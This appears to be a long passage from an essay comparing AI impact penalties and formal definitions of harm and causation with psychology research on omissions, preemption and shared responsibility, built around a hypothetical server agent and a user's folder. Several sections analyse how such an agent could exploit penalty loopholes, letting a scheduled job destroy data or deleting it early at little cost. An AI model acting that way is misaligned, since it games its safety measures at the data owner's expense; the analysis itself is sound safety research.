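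Some people do object to interventions that put someone else at risk. In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) described a mechanic who sees a runaway train and can switch it to another track, with men working at the bottom of both. Participants ranked his conduct in four versions of the story. Of the 32 who gave usable answers, 10 thought better of him for diverting the train from three men to two than for leaving it on course for two, but 9 thought worse of him for diverting it. Some accused him of playing God. But cancelling the job endangers nobody, so the experiment gives little support to a penalty of 0.99.

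### What the owner could expect

The definitions of harm can give case 2 a score above zero because they don't have to use inaction as the default. The owner's utility is again 1 with the folder and 0 without it. If the default is to do nothing, the actual and default actions are the same, so the counterfactual harm is 0. If the default is to cancel the job, the folder would certainly have survived under the default, so the harm is 1.

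This affects how an agent that maximizes U − λh behaves. If the default is to do nothing, the agent still has some reason to cancel the job, because its objective includes the owner's utility. It will give up at most 1 unit of her utility elsewhere to save the folder, for instance by delaying other work. If the default is to cancel and λ is 10, it will give up as much as 11 units. Under the formula, failing to cancel is a missed benefit with the first default and a harm with the second, although the agent does the same thing in both cases.

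In the golf club examples from *Counterfactual harm*, the default depends on whether Alice has an obligation to Bob. In the first, Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs he would have liked. She has no obligation to give him any, so the default is to give nothing and the harm is 0. If Alice is instead a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over and the harm is 1. Both examples have the same causal model, whose only equation is that Bob has the clubs if and only if Alice gives them to him.

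*A Causal Analysis of Harm* makes the same point with a default utility. A diner thinks about leaving a tip but keeps the money. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and almost always get them, the default can reasonably be the waiter's welfare with the tip, so the diner harmed him. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the diner did not harm him. Even the golf clubs can be owed, if a professional golfer has bought his loyal caddy a new set at the start of every season. The caddy can then plausibly complain when the clubs don't arrive. The formulas represent all three claims as a default, although Bob's comes from a purchase, the waiter's from a custom and the caddy's from a habit.

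Under the actual-cause definition, the agent's failure to cancel the job is a cause of the loss, because cancelling the job would have saved the folder. Whether the omission is also a harm depends on the owner's default utility. If she was entitled to the folder, her default is 1 and the agent harmed her. Otherwise it is 0 and the agent only failed to benefit her.

She seems obviously entitled to her own folder, but the default utility doesn't specify who owed it to her. If her default is 1, by this definition every colleague and every program that could have cancelled the job also harmed her. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* mentions someone who promises to water a neighbour's plants and doesn't. If the neighbour's default is living plants, everyone else on the street who could have watered them also harmed the neighbour. *Cause by Omission and Norm* (Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard, 2016) uses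 the term "selection problem" for the difficulty of explaining why people pick out one omission as the cause.

A default action handles the plants case better than a default utility does, because it is defined for the agent rather than the victim. The default is to water the plants for the person who promised and to do nothing for everyone else. The default utility did better in the case of the doctor whose patient had a rare allergic reaction. A modeller could get the right answer about the plants with default utilities by leaving the other neighbours out of the model, but would have to know about the promise to decide whom to leave out.

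The table gives the scores for the two cases. "Nothing owed" means a default of inaction for counterfactual harm and a default utility of 0 for the actual-cause definition.

| Measure | Case 2, nothing owed | Case 2, rescue or folder owed | Case 5, the rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, absolute difference | 0 | 0 | γⁿ |
| Attainable utility, losses only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual harm | 0 | 1 | 0 |
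| Actual cause with a default utility | 0 | 1 | 0 |

### How people judge omissions

Omission bias is the tendency to judge a harmful omission less severely than an equally harmful act. In the first experiment by Spranca and colleagues, 57 students read about John, an amateur tennis player who must face the professional Ivan Lendl in a final. At dinner the night before, John knows that the house salad dressing contains cayenne pepper, to which Ivan is allergic. In some endings John recommends the dressing, and in others he says nothing when Ivan orders it himself. The students rated John's conduct from 0 (not immoral at all) to −100. They also rated Ellen, who witnesses a car accident and wants to protect the guilty driver, Lyle. She either tells the police that the other driver, Peter, was at fault or keeps quiet.

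For John, 65% of students rated each omission as less bad than either corresponding act, and only one student rated an omission as worse. For Ellen, 68% rated the omission as less bad, and nobody rated it as worse. The remaining third or so mostly saw no difference. Students who did see a difference rated the acts about 28 points lower than the omissions on average.

These students saw all the endings side by side, which may have encouraged them to look for differences. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the experiment with 313 Americans, each of whom read only one ending of each story. The table gives the average ratings, with the scale reversed so that 100 is the most immoral.

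| Ending | Acted | Kept silent |
|---|---|---|
| Ivan falls ill and John wins | 77.7 | 64.3 |
| Ivan falls ill but wins anyway | 78.9 | 70.2 |
| Police fine Peter, who is innocent | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| Police fine Lyle, who is guilty | 75.0 | 57.2 |

Participants rated silence less immoral than action in every row, by between 6 and 18 points. For each whole story, the difference was a little under half a standard deviation, much smaller than Jamison and colleagues' estimates for the original experiment. Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022) combined 21 samples from 13 articles in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* and found a similar average effect of 0.45 standard deviations. The 95% interval was wide, from 0.14 to 0.77. There was some sign that journals had favoured positive results, but the effect remained after most corrections for this.

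Omissions therefore count for less than acts in both human judgments and the inaction penalties, but the size of the reduction differs. In the experiment by Jamison and colleagues, silence received 76% to 92% of the immorality rating for acting, whereas an inaction baseline reduces the score to zero. Part of this gap probably comes from motive, because John wanted Ivan to fall ill and Ellen wanted Lyle to escape punishment. An agent that ignores a scheduled job may have no preference about what happens to the folder, and these experiments don't show how harshly people would judge it.

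### Do people think omissions are causes?

If people believed that omissions cause nothing, a score of zero would at least match their causal ratings. Some of the students' explanations suggest a similar belief. Of the 26 students who judged John's omission less harshly and answered the causation questions clearly, 22 said that he played a smaller causal part when he kept silent, and that this justified the milder rating. One wrote that John "doesn't plant the seed" but "just lets it grow". The replication can't confirm this, because the item that Jamison and colleagues labelled "causality" asked whether John *understood* that his behaviour would affect Ivan.

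Direct causal ratings show a much smaller gap. *A counterfactual explanation for the action effect in causal judgment* (Henne, Niemi and colleagues, 2019) used stories in which nobody gets hurt. In one, a motorboat starts only if its motor is in the lock position. Ned either puts it in that position or finds it there already and leaves it alone. Across three such stories, 806 people rated how much they agreed that the outcome happened because of what the character did or didn't do. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 6.25 for actions and 5.75 for inactions, so people clearly accepted both as causes.

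The half-point difference may arise because actions transfer force to their effects and inactions don't, or because people more readily imagine an action not happening than an inaction being replaced by an action. To separate these explanations, Henne and colleagues changed the stories so that either of two conditions was enough for the outcome. The boat would now start if the gear was in neutral, which it was, or if the motor was in the lock position. If force were the explanation, actions should still have been rated higher, but inactions averaged 4.11 and actions 2.72. The second explanation fits this result. People who read about the action may imagine Ned not doing it and notice that the boat would have started anyway. People who read about the inaction would be less likely to imagine the alternative and notice that the inaction made no difference.

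That explanation is still incomplete. Henne and colleagues also asked people how relevant the alternatives seemed, and the answers didn't account for the difference between actions and inactions.

Gerstenberg and Stephan (2021), in *A counterfactual simulation model of causation by omission*, extended the billiard-ball model to events that didn't happen and tested it in three experiments. On their account, expectations determine which alternative people imagine, and an omission seems more causal the surer people are that the alternative would have changed the outcome. If everyone expects the server agent to stop jobs that destroy unbacked data, people will imagine it doing so and see that the folder would have survived. Without that expectation, they may not think of the agent at all. The expectation has the same role as a default action, except that people supply it themselves.

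Others doubt that people understand an omission by contrasting it with an alternative. Khemlani, Bello and colleagues (2021), in *Much Ado About Nothing*, asked participants to list the possibilities consistent with an omission causing something. Participants tended to list the omission and its result first and most often, which suggests that they represent the omission directly. The study tested how people understand a causal statement they are given, not how they decide whether to accept it, so its results may be compatible with Gerstenberg and Stephan's. Either way, people readily understand that not doing something can be a cause.

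### A bias or a limit on duties?

Spranca and colleagues think it is a mistake to judge omissions more mildly, at least in cases like John's. They accept that omissions usually deserve some leniency, because people who fail to prevent harm often don't know about it, don't want it, or would have to make an effort to stop it. But John knew about the pepper, wanted Ivan to fall ill and could easily have warned him. On their view, people who still excuse his silence are applying a rule where the reasons for it are absent, like a student who uses the formula for the area of a parallelogram on a trapezoid.

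A second experiment tested this by making John's intention as clear as possible. In one ending, John is about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it himself. Of the 33 students who agreed that John's intention was the same in both endings, 10 still thought it more immoral to recommend the dressing, and none thought it more immoral to keep silent. Equal intentions therefore don't eliminate the effect, though it was less common than in the first experiment.

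Spranca and colleagues also borrow an argument from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. John has only a few ways of getting Ivan to eat the dressing but many ways of not stopping him, and it is hard to see why that difference should matter morally. They say the morally relevant question is whether John could have changed the outcome by choosing differently. Their later experiments suggest that people instead give some weight to whether the harm would have happened if the person had been absent or unaware. This comparison resembles an inaction baseline, so if Spranca and colleagues are right that giving it weight is a mistake, the impact formulas contain the same mistake.

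There is also evidence that the preference for omissions can make people worse off by their own standards, as when a patient accepts a greater chance of brain damage to avoid treatment. In another experiment, 48 participants considered an infection with a 20% chance of causing brain damage and a treatment that would prevent this but had a 15% chance of causing the same damage itself. They rated both options from the viewpoint of a doctor, a patient and a public health official. In 13% of these comparisons, participants preferred to do nothing, despite the higher risk. With the percentages swapped, they preferred the riskier treatment in only 2%. Most people chose the lower risk both times.

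Willemsen and Reuter (2016), in *Is there really an omission effect?*, argue that most of this research confuses omissions with weaker duties. If John recommends the dressing, he breaks a rule against hurting people, but it is less clear what rule he breaks by keeping silent. One of Spranca's students said, "It isn't John's responsibility to warn Ivan". When Willemsen and Reuter compared acts and omissions that broke equivalent norms, the difference in moral judgment disappeared, even if the agent foresaw and intended the harm. *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment norms* notes that societies tend to have more norms against acts than against omissions. That alone could make omissions seem more innocent on average.

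The treatment experiment is hard to explain this way, because a doctor has a duty to treat patients as well as a duty not to injure them. Even from the doctor's viewpoint, participants rated inaction an average of 11 points higher than treatment when the risks were balanced. Yeung and colleagues found some indication that a person's role affects the size of the omission effect, but they had too few studies to be confident. Most likely, differences in duty explain much of the effect, and some people also have a preference for inaction that is harder to defend.

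There are practical reasons to limit the duty to prevent harm. Spranca and colleagues mention that when people know others may not help them, they look after themselves, which is sometimes the most efficient way to prevent harm. An owner who knows agents won't rescue her files has more reason to back them up. An agent may also see what a job will delete without knowing why someone scheduled it. If the agent had to prevent every loss it could foresee, it would keep cancelling deletions that people intended.

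But a general exemption for omissions is easy to exploit. *The omission strategy* proposes that people tend to choose omissions over acts because others judge omissions less harshly. Participants think it is more wrong to poison someone than to withhold the antidote, so a person who wants the victim dead and fears condemnation has a reason to withhold it. The server agent has a similar incentive if it needs disk space, because it is penalized for deleting the folder itself but not for waiting for the job to delete it.

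A narrower duty would be for the agent to tell the owner about the job and let her decide. A warning takes very little effort and lets the deletion go ahead if she intended it, so neither the effort nor not knowing her intentions is much of an excuse for silence. Yet the absolute difference discourages even a warning. If the rollouts include the owner's reaction and she cancels the job, the folder survives because of the warning, and the penalty is again γⁿ.

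Judging Case 2 therefore requires knowing what the agent was there to do, which an inaction baseline doesn't take into account. Ignoring the job may be a forgivable failure to help if the agent was only supposed to clear old logs. But if the owner had put it in charge of protecting her files, ignoring the job would be the failure she was relying on it to avoid, and the penalty would still be zero.

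## Preemption: harm that would have happened anyway

In case 3 of the folder example, the agent deletes the folder n steps before the scheduled job would have. The owner ends up without the folder either way, so by the but-for test the agent did not cause the loss, even though its command destroyed the folder. When n is small, a penalty based on inaction rollouts is close to zero, while definitions designed to handle preemption give the maximum score. People's judgments probably lie in between, nearer the maximum.

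### The price of deleting early

Suppose again that the only auxiliary goal is opening the folder, and that the formula adds up the differences between the two rollouts. After the agent's deletion, the folder is missing from the start. In the baseline rollout it exists until step n. With the same weights as for the rescue in case 5, the penalty is

(1 − γ)(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) = 1 − γⁿ

With γ at 0.99, this is 0.01 if the job was one step away and 0.45 if it was sixty steps away. Counting only losses gives the same result, because the agent gains no abilities by deleting the folder.

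The penalty for saving the folder is γⁿ, so the penalties for saving it and for deleting it early always add up to 1. One step before the job runs, the agent loses 99 times as much reward for cancelling the job as for deleting the folder. Saving the folder carries the larger penalty whenever the job is due within 68 steps.

The low score comes from the rollouts. Without them, the formula compares the two states immediately after the action, when the folder would still have existed, and the penalty is 1 whatever n is. If the formula compares the futures at a single later time, as Turner and colleagues do, the penalty is 1 if that time is before the job and 0 if it is after. Researchers added rollouts to detect damage that an agent sets up in advance, but rollouts also reduce the penalty for damage that was already going to happen.

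1 − γⁿ is a reasonable estimate of what the owner loses, since she loses n steps of use. But the weight γ gives each step doesn't depend on her plans. If she was about to copy the folder to another disk, she might have needed only one more step.

The simple version of counterfactual harm gives a harm of 0 in the folder example if the default is to do nothing and the owner cares only about whether she ends up with the folder. *Counterfactual harm* illustrates the same problem with a theft. Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs just before Eve would have. Let A be 1 if Alice robs him and E be 1 if Eve does, with E = 1 − A. Changing A to 0 changes E to 1, so Bob loses his clubs anyway and the harm is 0. The path-specific version blocks the route from A to E, which keeps E at its actual value of 0. Bob then keeps his clubs when A is 0, so the harm is 1. Blocking the route from the agent's deletion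 to the job's deletion also gives a harm of 1 in the folder example.

Richens and colleagues accept the 0. Alice's robbery stopped Eve from robbing Bob, which would have been equally bad, so its total effect on Bob was zero. They think people who call Alice's robbery harmful are referring to its direct effect.

### The heart attack and the cannonball

The actual-cause definition gives the same result without requiring the modeller to choose a route. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* illustrates this with Ben Bradley's example, in which Batman dies of a heart attack and a flaming cannonball hits his body a millisecond later. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive.

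Let H be 1 if Batman has a heart attack and C be 1 if the cannonball hits him. S is 1 if he dies of the heart attack, K is 1 if the cannonball kills him, and D is 1 if he is dead. The equations are S = H and D = max(S, K), and K is 1 only if C is 1 and S is 0, because the cannonball can't kill him if the heart attack already has.

| | H | C | S | K | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
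| No heart attack | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No heart attack, with K held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Batman dies in the middle row, which is the but-for test, but lives in the last row, which holds K at its actual value of 0. The heart attack therefore caused him to be dead rather than alive. If he prefers being alive and his default utility is that of being alive, it also harmed him.

The last row describes a strange event in which a cannonball hits a living man and fails to kill him. Nobody thinks this would have happened, but supposing it lets us set the backup aside. The same procedure does not make the cannonball a cause. Without the cannonball, Batman could survive only if S were 0, but S was actually 1, so the definition doesn't let us hold it at 0.

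In the folder example, H is the agent's command and C is the scheduled job. K is 0 because the job finds nothing to delete. With K held at 0, the folder survives if the agent does nothing, so the agent caused the loss and the job did not. With a default utility of 1, the agent harmed the owner. It also strictly harmed her, because doing nothing would not have left her worse off, and the quantitative definition gives a harm of 1.

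| Measure for case 3 | Job 1 step away | Job 60 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility with summed rollouts | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Attainable utility without rollouts | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual harm, simple | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual harm, path-specific | 1 | 1 |
| Actual cause with a default utility | 1 | 1 |

Beckers and colleagues mention another way to model the heart attack, with a separate variable for whether Batman is alive at each moment. A rollout also follows the state from moment to moment, but it then adds up the differences, so a death that comes a millisecond early adds almost nothing to the total.

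They also give a military example, in which rebels are about to attack a refugee camp and kill everyone there. A drone misidentifies the refugee camp as the rebels' camp and bombs it. The refugees would have died anyway, but it seems wrong to say that the drone didn't harm them.

### What people call the cause

One of David Mandel's studies of causal and counterfactual judgments used a preemption story about a criminal. An assassin puts a slow poison in the criminal's drink, but before it can kill him, another assassin runs the criminal's car off the road and he dies in the explosion. Mandel's theory predicts that people will name the crash as the cause, but will change something else, such as the victim's life of crime, when they imagine how the death could have been avoided.

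In *Causal Selection and Counterfactual Reasoning*, Jiménez-Leal (2013) suspected that Mandel's results depended on his wording. Mandel had asked one question about the causes of the death and another about changes that would make the "outcome" of the story different. Jiménez-Leal asked both questions about the same event. In the second experiment, 44 students listed causes of the death and ways of undoing it, then rated each from 0 to 10. In the third, 41 students rated three factors that Jiménez-Leal supplied.

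| Factor | Experiment 2: as a cause | Experiment 2: as a way to undo the death | Experiment 3: as a cause | Experiment 3: as a way to undo the death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life of crime | 8.3 | 8.3 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Poison | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Crash | 7.7 | 3.4 | 6.0 | 4.9 |

The life of crime and the poison got similar ratings on both questions, so the general separation that Mandel's theory predicts did not appear. Only the crash, which is the preempting event, showed a gap. Students thought it was an important cause but a poor way to undo the death, presumably because the poison would still have killed him. The gap was much smaller in the third experiment, where the overall effect of the question on the ratings fell just short of statistical significance.

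Some defenders of the but-for test would describe the outcome more exactly, as death from burns rather than death that day, so that it depends on the crash. Jiménez-Leal tried this in the first experiment by asking some students about the death "due to the fatal burns". They rated the crash 7.4 as a cause but only 4.1 as a way to undo the event, so the more exact description didn't make the two ratings agree.

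Under the actual-cause definition, the poison in the simple model of the story caused nothing, like the cannonball, yet 73% of students in the second experiment listed it as a cause. Some may have had a different model in mind. One participant reasoned that without the poison the victim would have had better reflexes and could have driven away, which would make the poison a cause of the crash. Jiménez-Leal concludes that preemption stories are a poor test of how people select causes. At the least, people may not share the designer's model, even of a short story.

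Gerstenberg and colleagues' distinction between affecting *whether* an outcome occurs and affecting *how* it occurs also applies here. The agent in case 3 did not affect whether the owner ended up without the folder. But it did affect how, because the folder would have disappeared slightly later if the agent had sent the command slightly later. The agent is like ball B in the three-ball clip, which got a fairly high rating for knocking ball E through the gate although ball A would otherwise have done so.

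However, participants did not say that ball A prevented ball B from going through the gate when an obstacle would have stopped B anyway. People might therefore agree that the agent destroyed the folder but be less willing to say that the agent prevented the owner from keeping it.

Preemption also affects how people judge the backup. Cushman found that when someone tried and failed to cause harm, participants assigned them less blame and punishment if the harm then happened by independent means than if it didn't happen at all. He proposes that in one process of moral judgment, people start with the harm and look for whoever caused it. If a colleague had maliciously scheduled the job, people might blame her less because the agent caused the loss first. The but-for test doesn't explain this, since neither she nor the agent alone made a difference to the final loss.

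### Responsibility when someone else could have done it

People do take backups into account when they assign responsibility. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, asked people to imagine villages that build ships. Each ship needs a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor. If one of them had been too busy, the village would have asked others in the same trade, one at a time. The probability of finding a replacement is

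replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₘ)

Here m is the number of possible replacements and p₁ to pₘ are their probabilities of agreeing. Replaceability is 0.98 with three replacements who would each agree 75% of the time, and 0.58 with three who would each agree 25% of the time. Under Wu and Gerstenberg's counterfactual replacement model, a person's responsibility falls as replaceability rises.

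The three experiments each had 100 participants, who rated each contributor's responsibility from 0 to 100. Half rated craftspeople building a ship, and half rated gears in a machine, where other gears could replace a broken one. The ship was always built and the machine always worked. The last column of the table gives the fitted drop in the rating as replaceability rises from 0 to 1.

| Experiment | What varied | Correlation with ratings (people / gears) | Drop in points (people / gears) |
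|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number of replacements | 0.99 / 0.96 | 28 / 42 |
| 2 | Number and availability of replacements | 0.91 / 0.92 | 13 / 19 |
| 3 | The same, and the contributor's own availability | 0.92 / 0.98 | 16 / 24 |

In the first experiment, the fitted equation gives a craftsperson with no possible replacement a rating of 88. The rating falls to 77 with one replacement, 70 with two and 66 with three. Each additional replacement also lowers Halpern's degree of responsibility, which is 1/(N + 1) for N replacements, by less than the one before. But with three replacements it has fallen from 1 to 1/4, whereas the fitted rating is still about three-quarters of its original value.

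The first experiment could not show whether people were imagining replacements or just counting them, so the second varied how likely each replacement was to be busy. A craftsperson with four replacements who were likely to be free got an average rating of 63.3, compared with 69.5 when all four were likely to be busy. For craftspeople, a version of the model that ignored availability did clearly worse than the full model, with a correlation of 0.78. For gears, it did about as well as the full model, so the evidence against counting is weaker for gears.

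The third experiment tested a rival theory, counterfactual potency, which multiplies how easily we can imagine the person not acting by how likely the outcome would then have been to change. The theory makes a determined killer less responsible than a hesitant one, because it is harder to imagine the determined killer not acting. Potency correlated with the ratings at only 0.63 for craftspeople and 0.12 for gears. Participants assigned more responsibility to gears that were less likely to break, the opposite of what potency predicts. The corresponding effect for craftspeople was uncertain, perhaps because some participants thought busy people had put in less effort and others thought they must be more skilled.

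A minority ignored replacements. In the first experiment, a model in which every contributor is equally responsible best described 18 of the 50 people who rated craftspeople. One participant explained that the ship needed all three trades, no matter how many people were available.

All these outcomes were good, so the ratings are closer to credit than to blame. Wu and Gerstenberg extend the model to bad outcomes only in their discussion, where they predict that a person will get less blame if someone else would probably have done the same. They cite an experiment by Falk and Szech in which more people agreed to kill a mouse for money when trading in a market than when deciding alone. But the experiment is evidence about how people excuse themselves, and the victim or an onlooker may not accept the excuse.

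Wu and Gerstenberg also cite *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (Gantman, Sternisko and colleagues, 2020), which describes an oil spill where one company made the decisions about a faulty rig and another installed it. People generally hold those who decide more responsible than those who carry out the decision. Wu and Gerstenberg suggest that this may be because someone else could easily have done the installing. But the two companies also did different things, so replaceability isn't the only possible explanation.

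### A cause with a discount

These findings appear to conflict. People call the preempting event a cause even though the outcome would have happened without it, but they assign less responsibility when a substitute was ready.

The two findings are compatible partly because they concern different questions. A causal question is about what an event did, which doesn't change even if another event would have had the same effect. A question about responsibility can also be about the person, and Wu and Gerstenberg suggest that people then compare that person with others who might have been in the same position. They point out that jurors in negligence cases ask what a reasonable person would have done in the defendant's position and, separately, whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct.

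Across the three experiments, if a replacement were certain, a craftsperson's fitted responsibility rating would fall by between about a sixth and a third, whereas a but-for test would lower it to zero. A craftsperson with four readily available replacements had a replaceability above 0.99 on the fitted probabilities, so the ship would almost certainly have been built without her, but people still rated her responsibility at 63.

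The distinction between whether and how gives a similar result. If people give some weight to each, an agent that made the whole difference to how the folder disappeared but none to whether it did should get a lower rating than in case 1, but one well above zero. This prediction comes from experiments with billiard balls and shipbuilders, so the reduction for a destructive agent could be larger or smaller. It could be smaller if, as Wu and Gerstenberg suggest, people hold those who break norms more responsible because it is harder to imagine someone else doing the same.

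The shipbuilding replacements also differ from the scheduled job. Another carpenter would have been called only if the first had refused, and might have said no, whereas the job was already going to run. People may treat an approaching loss as a better excuse than a possible substitute. They may also treat it as a worse one if they think the agent should have used the remaining time to prevent the loss.

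### An agent that expects the loss anyway

An inaction baseline reduces an agent's penalty for a loss that would have happened anyway. If the agent deletes the folder one step before the job would have deleted it, the penalty is 99% smaller. With λ at 0.67, the agent will then delete the folder for any reward above 0.0067.

This has some merit. If the job is certain to run at the next step and the agent needs the disk space now to save the owner's other files, deleting the folder early is sensible. A path-specific or actual-cause penalty of 1 would make the agent give up as much as 0.67 in reward to avoid destroying something that was about to disappear. The agent could instead wait for the job and incur no penalty, but the other files might then be lost.

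But the low price is correct only if the agent's forecast is. Suppose there is a probability c that the owner would have noticed the job and cancelled it before it ran. The baseline then includes a chance that the folder survives, and the penalty becomes

1 − (1 − c)γⁿ

When the job is one step away and c is 0.2, the penalty is about 0.21, more than twenty times what it is when c is 0. A small error about what the owner would have done therefore changes the penalty far more than a small error about when the job was due.

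The agent can't easily correct that error through experience, because once it has deleted the folder, nobody can observe whether the owner would have cancelled the job. An agent that always expects the job to run will find the folder gone at the scheduled time, as it predicted, but only because it deleted the folder itself. If it waits, the owner can still intervene, and the agent learns whether its forecast was right.

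## Overdetermination: harm that several agents were each enough to cause

In case 4 of the folder example, two agents delete the folder at the same moment, and either deletion alone would have been enough. No scheduled job would have deleted the folder, so it would have survived if both agents had left it alone, yet a penalty with an inaction baseline is zero for each of them. People tend to assign someone in this position less responsibility than a person who acted alone, but still well above zero.

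### Two deletions and no penalty

If the first agent had done nothing, the second would still have deleted the folder, so the first agent's penalty is 0. The second agent's penalty is 0 for the same reason, so the total penalty is 0 even though the owner has lost her folder. Rollouts don't change this, because the folder is missing from both futures at every step.

This assumes that each agent knows what the other will do. An agent that didn't know about the other would predict a penalty of 1 for deleting the folder and might leave it alone. If it thought the other would delete the folder with probability q, it would expect a penalty of 1 − q. So when the other agent is about to delete the folder, an agent that predicts this more accurately expects a smaller penalty for deleting it.

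The penalties can also add up to too much. Suppose the server deletes a folder only if two agents both confirm the command, and both do. The folder would have survived if either agent had not confirmed, so each agent's penalty is 1 and the total is 2. When both agents confirm, the total penalty for losing one folder is therefore 2 if the server needs both confirmations and 0 if it needs only one.

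If the default is to do nothing, simple counterfactual harm is also 0 for each agent in case 4. The path-specific version gave a harm of 1 in case 3 by blocking the route from the agent's deletion to the job's. But in case 4 neither agent affects the other, so there is no such route to block.

The modified Halpern–Pearl definition counts the two deletions as a cause only together. Let A be 1 if the first agent deletes the folder and 0 if it doesn't, and define B the same way for the second agent. When we test A by changing it to 0, we may hold B fixed only at its actual value of 1. The folder is still gone, so A is not a cause by itself, and B fails the test in the same way. If we change both to 0, the folder survives, so the pair satisfies the definition and each deletion is "part of a cause". Halpern (2015) remarks in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* that what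 we ordinarily call causes often correspond to such parts. The two earlier versions of the definition let us set B to 0 when testing A, so they count each deletion as a cause by itself.

Beckers and colleagues built their definition of harm on the modified version, so on a strict reading, the two deletions together harmed the owner but neither did so alone. If we also count parts of a cause as causes, each agent harmed her.

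| Measure, for each agent | Either deletion is enough | The server needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | 0 | 1 |
| Counterfactual harm, simple or path-specific | 0 | 1 |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl definition | part of a cause | cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1 |

Counting parts as causes can still leave out an agent that took part in the harm. Suppose the second agent deletes the folder only because it copies whatever the first one does. If the first had refrained, neither would have deleted the folder, so the first agent's deletion is a cause by itself. The second agent's deletion is then not part of a cause, because the definition excludes anything inessential. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) criticizes a similar result, in which a gang leader is the only cause of a victim's death. If one agent on a server directs others, the definition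 could likewise imply that the agents under it caused nothing.

The definition is also very sensitive to timing. If one command arrives a millisecond before the other, case 4 becomes preemption, and the earlier agent is the whole cause. The server's log may not be precise enough to show which came first. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) proposes treating a possible cause as preempted only when independent evidence supports this, and argues that the two main theories in the Halpern–Pearl tradition violate this principle. Under this rule, two deletions with the same timestamp would both remain candidates.

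### A fraction for each agent

The last row of the table uses Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make an agent pivotal. An agent is pivotal if changing its choice would have changed the outcome. In case 4, each agent would be pivotal if the other refrained, so N is 1 and each has a degree of 1/2. With three agents, each has a degree of 1/3. In an eleven-member vote won 10 to 1, four others must switch before any one winning vote is pivotal, so each winner has a degree of 1/5.

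These fractions need not add up to 1. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six voters on the winning side has a degree of 1. *Responsibility and blame* also uses the fraction to measure how well a system tolerates faults. If each component has a degree of 1/3, the system still works after any two fail. Similarly, if three agents are each deleting the folder, stopping two of them would not save it.

An agent often doesn't know what the others will do. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame deals with this by averaging the degree of responsibility over the possibilities. If the other agent will delete the folder with probability q, the degree of blame is

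q · 1/2 + (1 − q) · 1 = 1 − q/2

The expected inaction penalty is 1 − q. When q is 0.9, the degree of blame is 0.55 and the penalty is 0.1. With two agents, blame never falls below 1/2, however sure each is that the other will act.

### Blame in teams

Psychologists have mostly tested the fraction with team games, where the rules make it easy to count changes. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) reviews one such experiment, by Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010). Each participant joined three imaginary players in estimating the number of triangles in a drawing. In one version, the team won if anyone got the number exactly right. In another, it lost if anyone was off by more than two.

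Participants then rated each player's credit or blame from 0 to 10. When several players had each done enough to decide the result, ratings fell as N rose, and 1/(N + 1) explained them better than the but-for test. But the fraction did not account for how badly people had played. Participants blamed players more for being off by four than for being off by three, although either was enough to lose the game.

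These results could also have arisen if people divided a fixed amount of blame among everyone who failed, or decided that a task was hard because many players failed it. *Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) tested these explanations with teams whose members had different roles. In the first experiment, 83 students read about four chefs on a cooking show. A and B each made a starter, C made the main course and D made dessert. The team needed a good main course, a good dessert and at least one good starter. The second experiment gave 61 students a computer game with the same structure. The table shows the average blame for A, who always failed.

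| Who succeeded | 1/(N + 1) for A | Experiment 1 (scale 1–7) | Experiment 2 (scale 0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/3 | 5.55 | 5.75 |
| B, the other starter | 1/4 | 4.46 | 3.69 |
| C, the main course | 1/2 | 5.43 | 6.00 |
| C and D | 1 | not tested | 6.95 |

A got less blame when B had succeeded, making a second starter unnecessary, than when C had succeeded, so people weren't simply dividing blame among those who failed. The fraction predicts this but exaggerates the differences. In the second experiment, it quadruples between the second row and the last, while blame less than doubled. C's success alone also did not significantly raise A's blame.

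The fraction had a more systematic failure when all four chefs did badly. N is 2 for everyone in that case, but participants blamed C and D more than A and B. Zultan and colleagues explain this by counting the different ways in which someone could have become pivotal. The only way for A is for C and D both to succeed. D has two ways, because C could have succeeded along with either A or B. They replace N with

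N = 1 / (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/nₖ)

Here k is the number of ways, and n₁ to nₖ are the numbers of changes they require. For D, N is 1/(1/2 + 1/2) = 1, so D's degree rises from 1/3 to 1/2, while A's stays at 1/3.

A third experiment, with 40 people, tested this on a team that needed D to succeed, along with either C or both A and B. When everyone failed, the new formula gave 0.6 for D, 0.5 for C and 0.33 each for A and B. Average blame followed the same order, at 19.3, 15.4 and about 13 on a scale up to 20. The original formula would have given C and D the same score. Neither formula explains why C's blame fell to 11.9 when B succeeded, since C was still one change away from being pivotal.

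### How much depended on each agent beforehand

Lagnado and colleagues later proposed that people consider both how close someone came to being pivotal and how critical that person seemed before anyone acted. In their simplest measure, a player has a criticality of 1 if the team can't win without them. If any one of several players would be enough, each has a criticality of 1 divided by the number of those players.

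In one experiment, 40 people rated how critical a player was in different teams and then how responsible the player was for the results. The fraction 1/(N + 1) correlated with the responsibility ratings at 0.77, and criticality alone at 0.67. A weighted combination reached 0.90 and cut the typical error from 19.6 points to 10.8.

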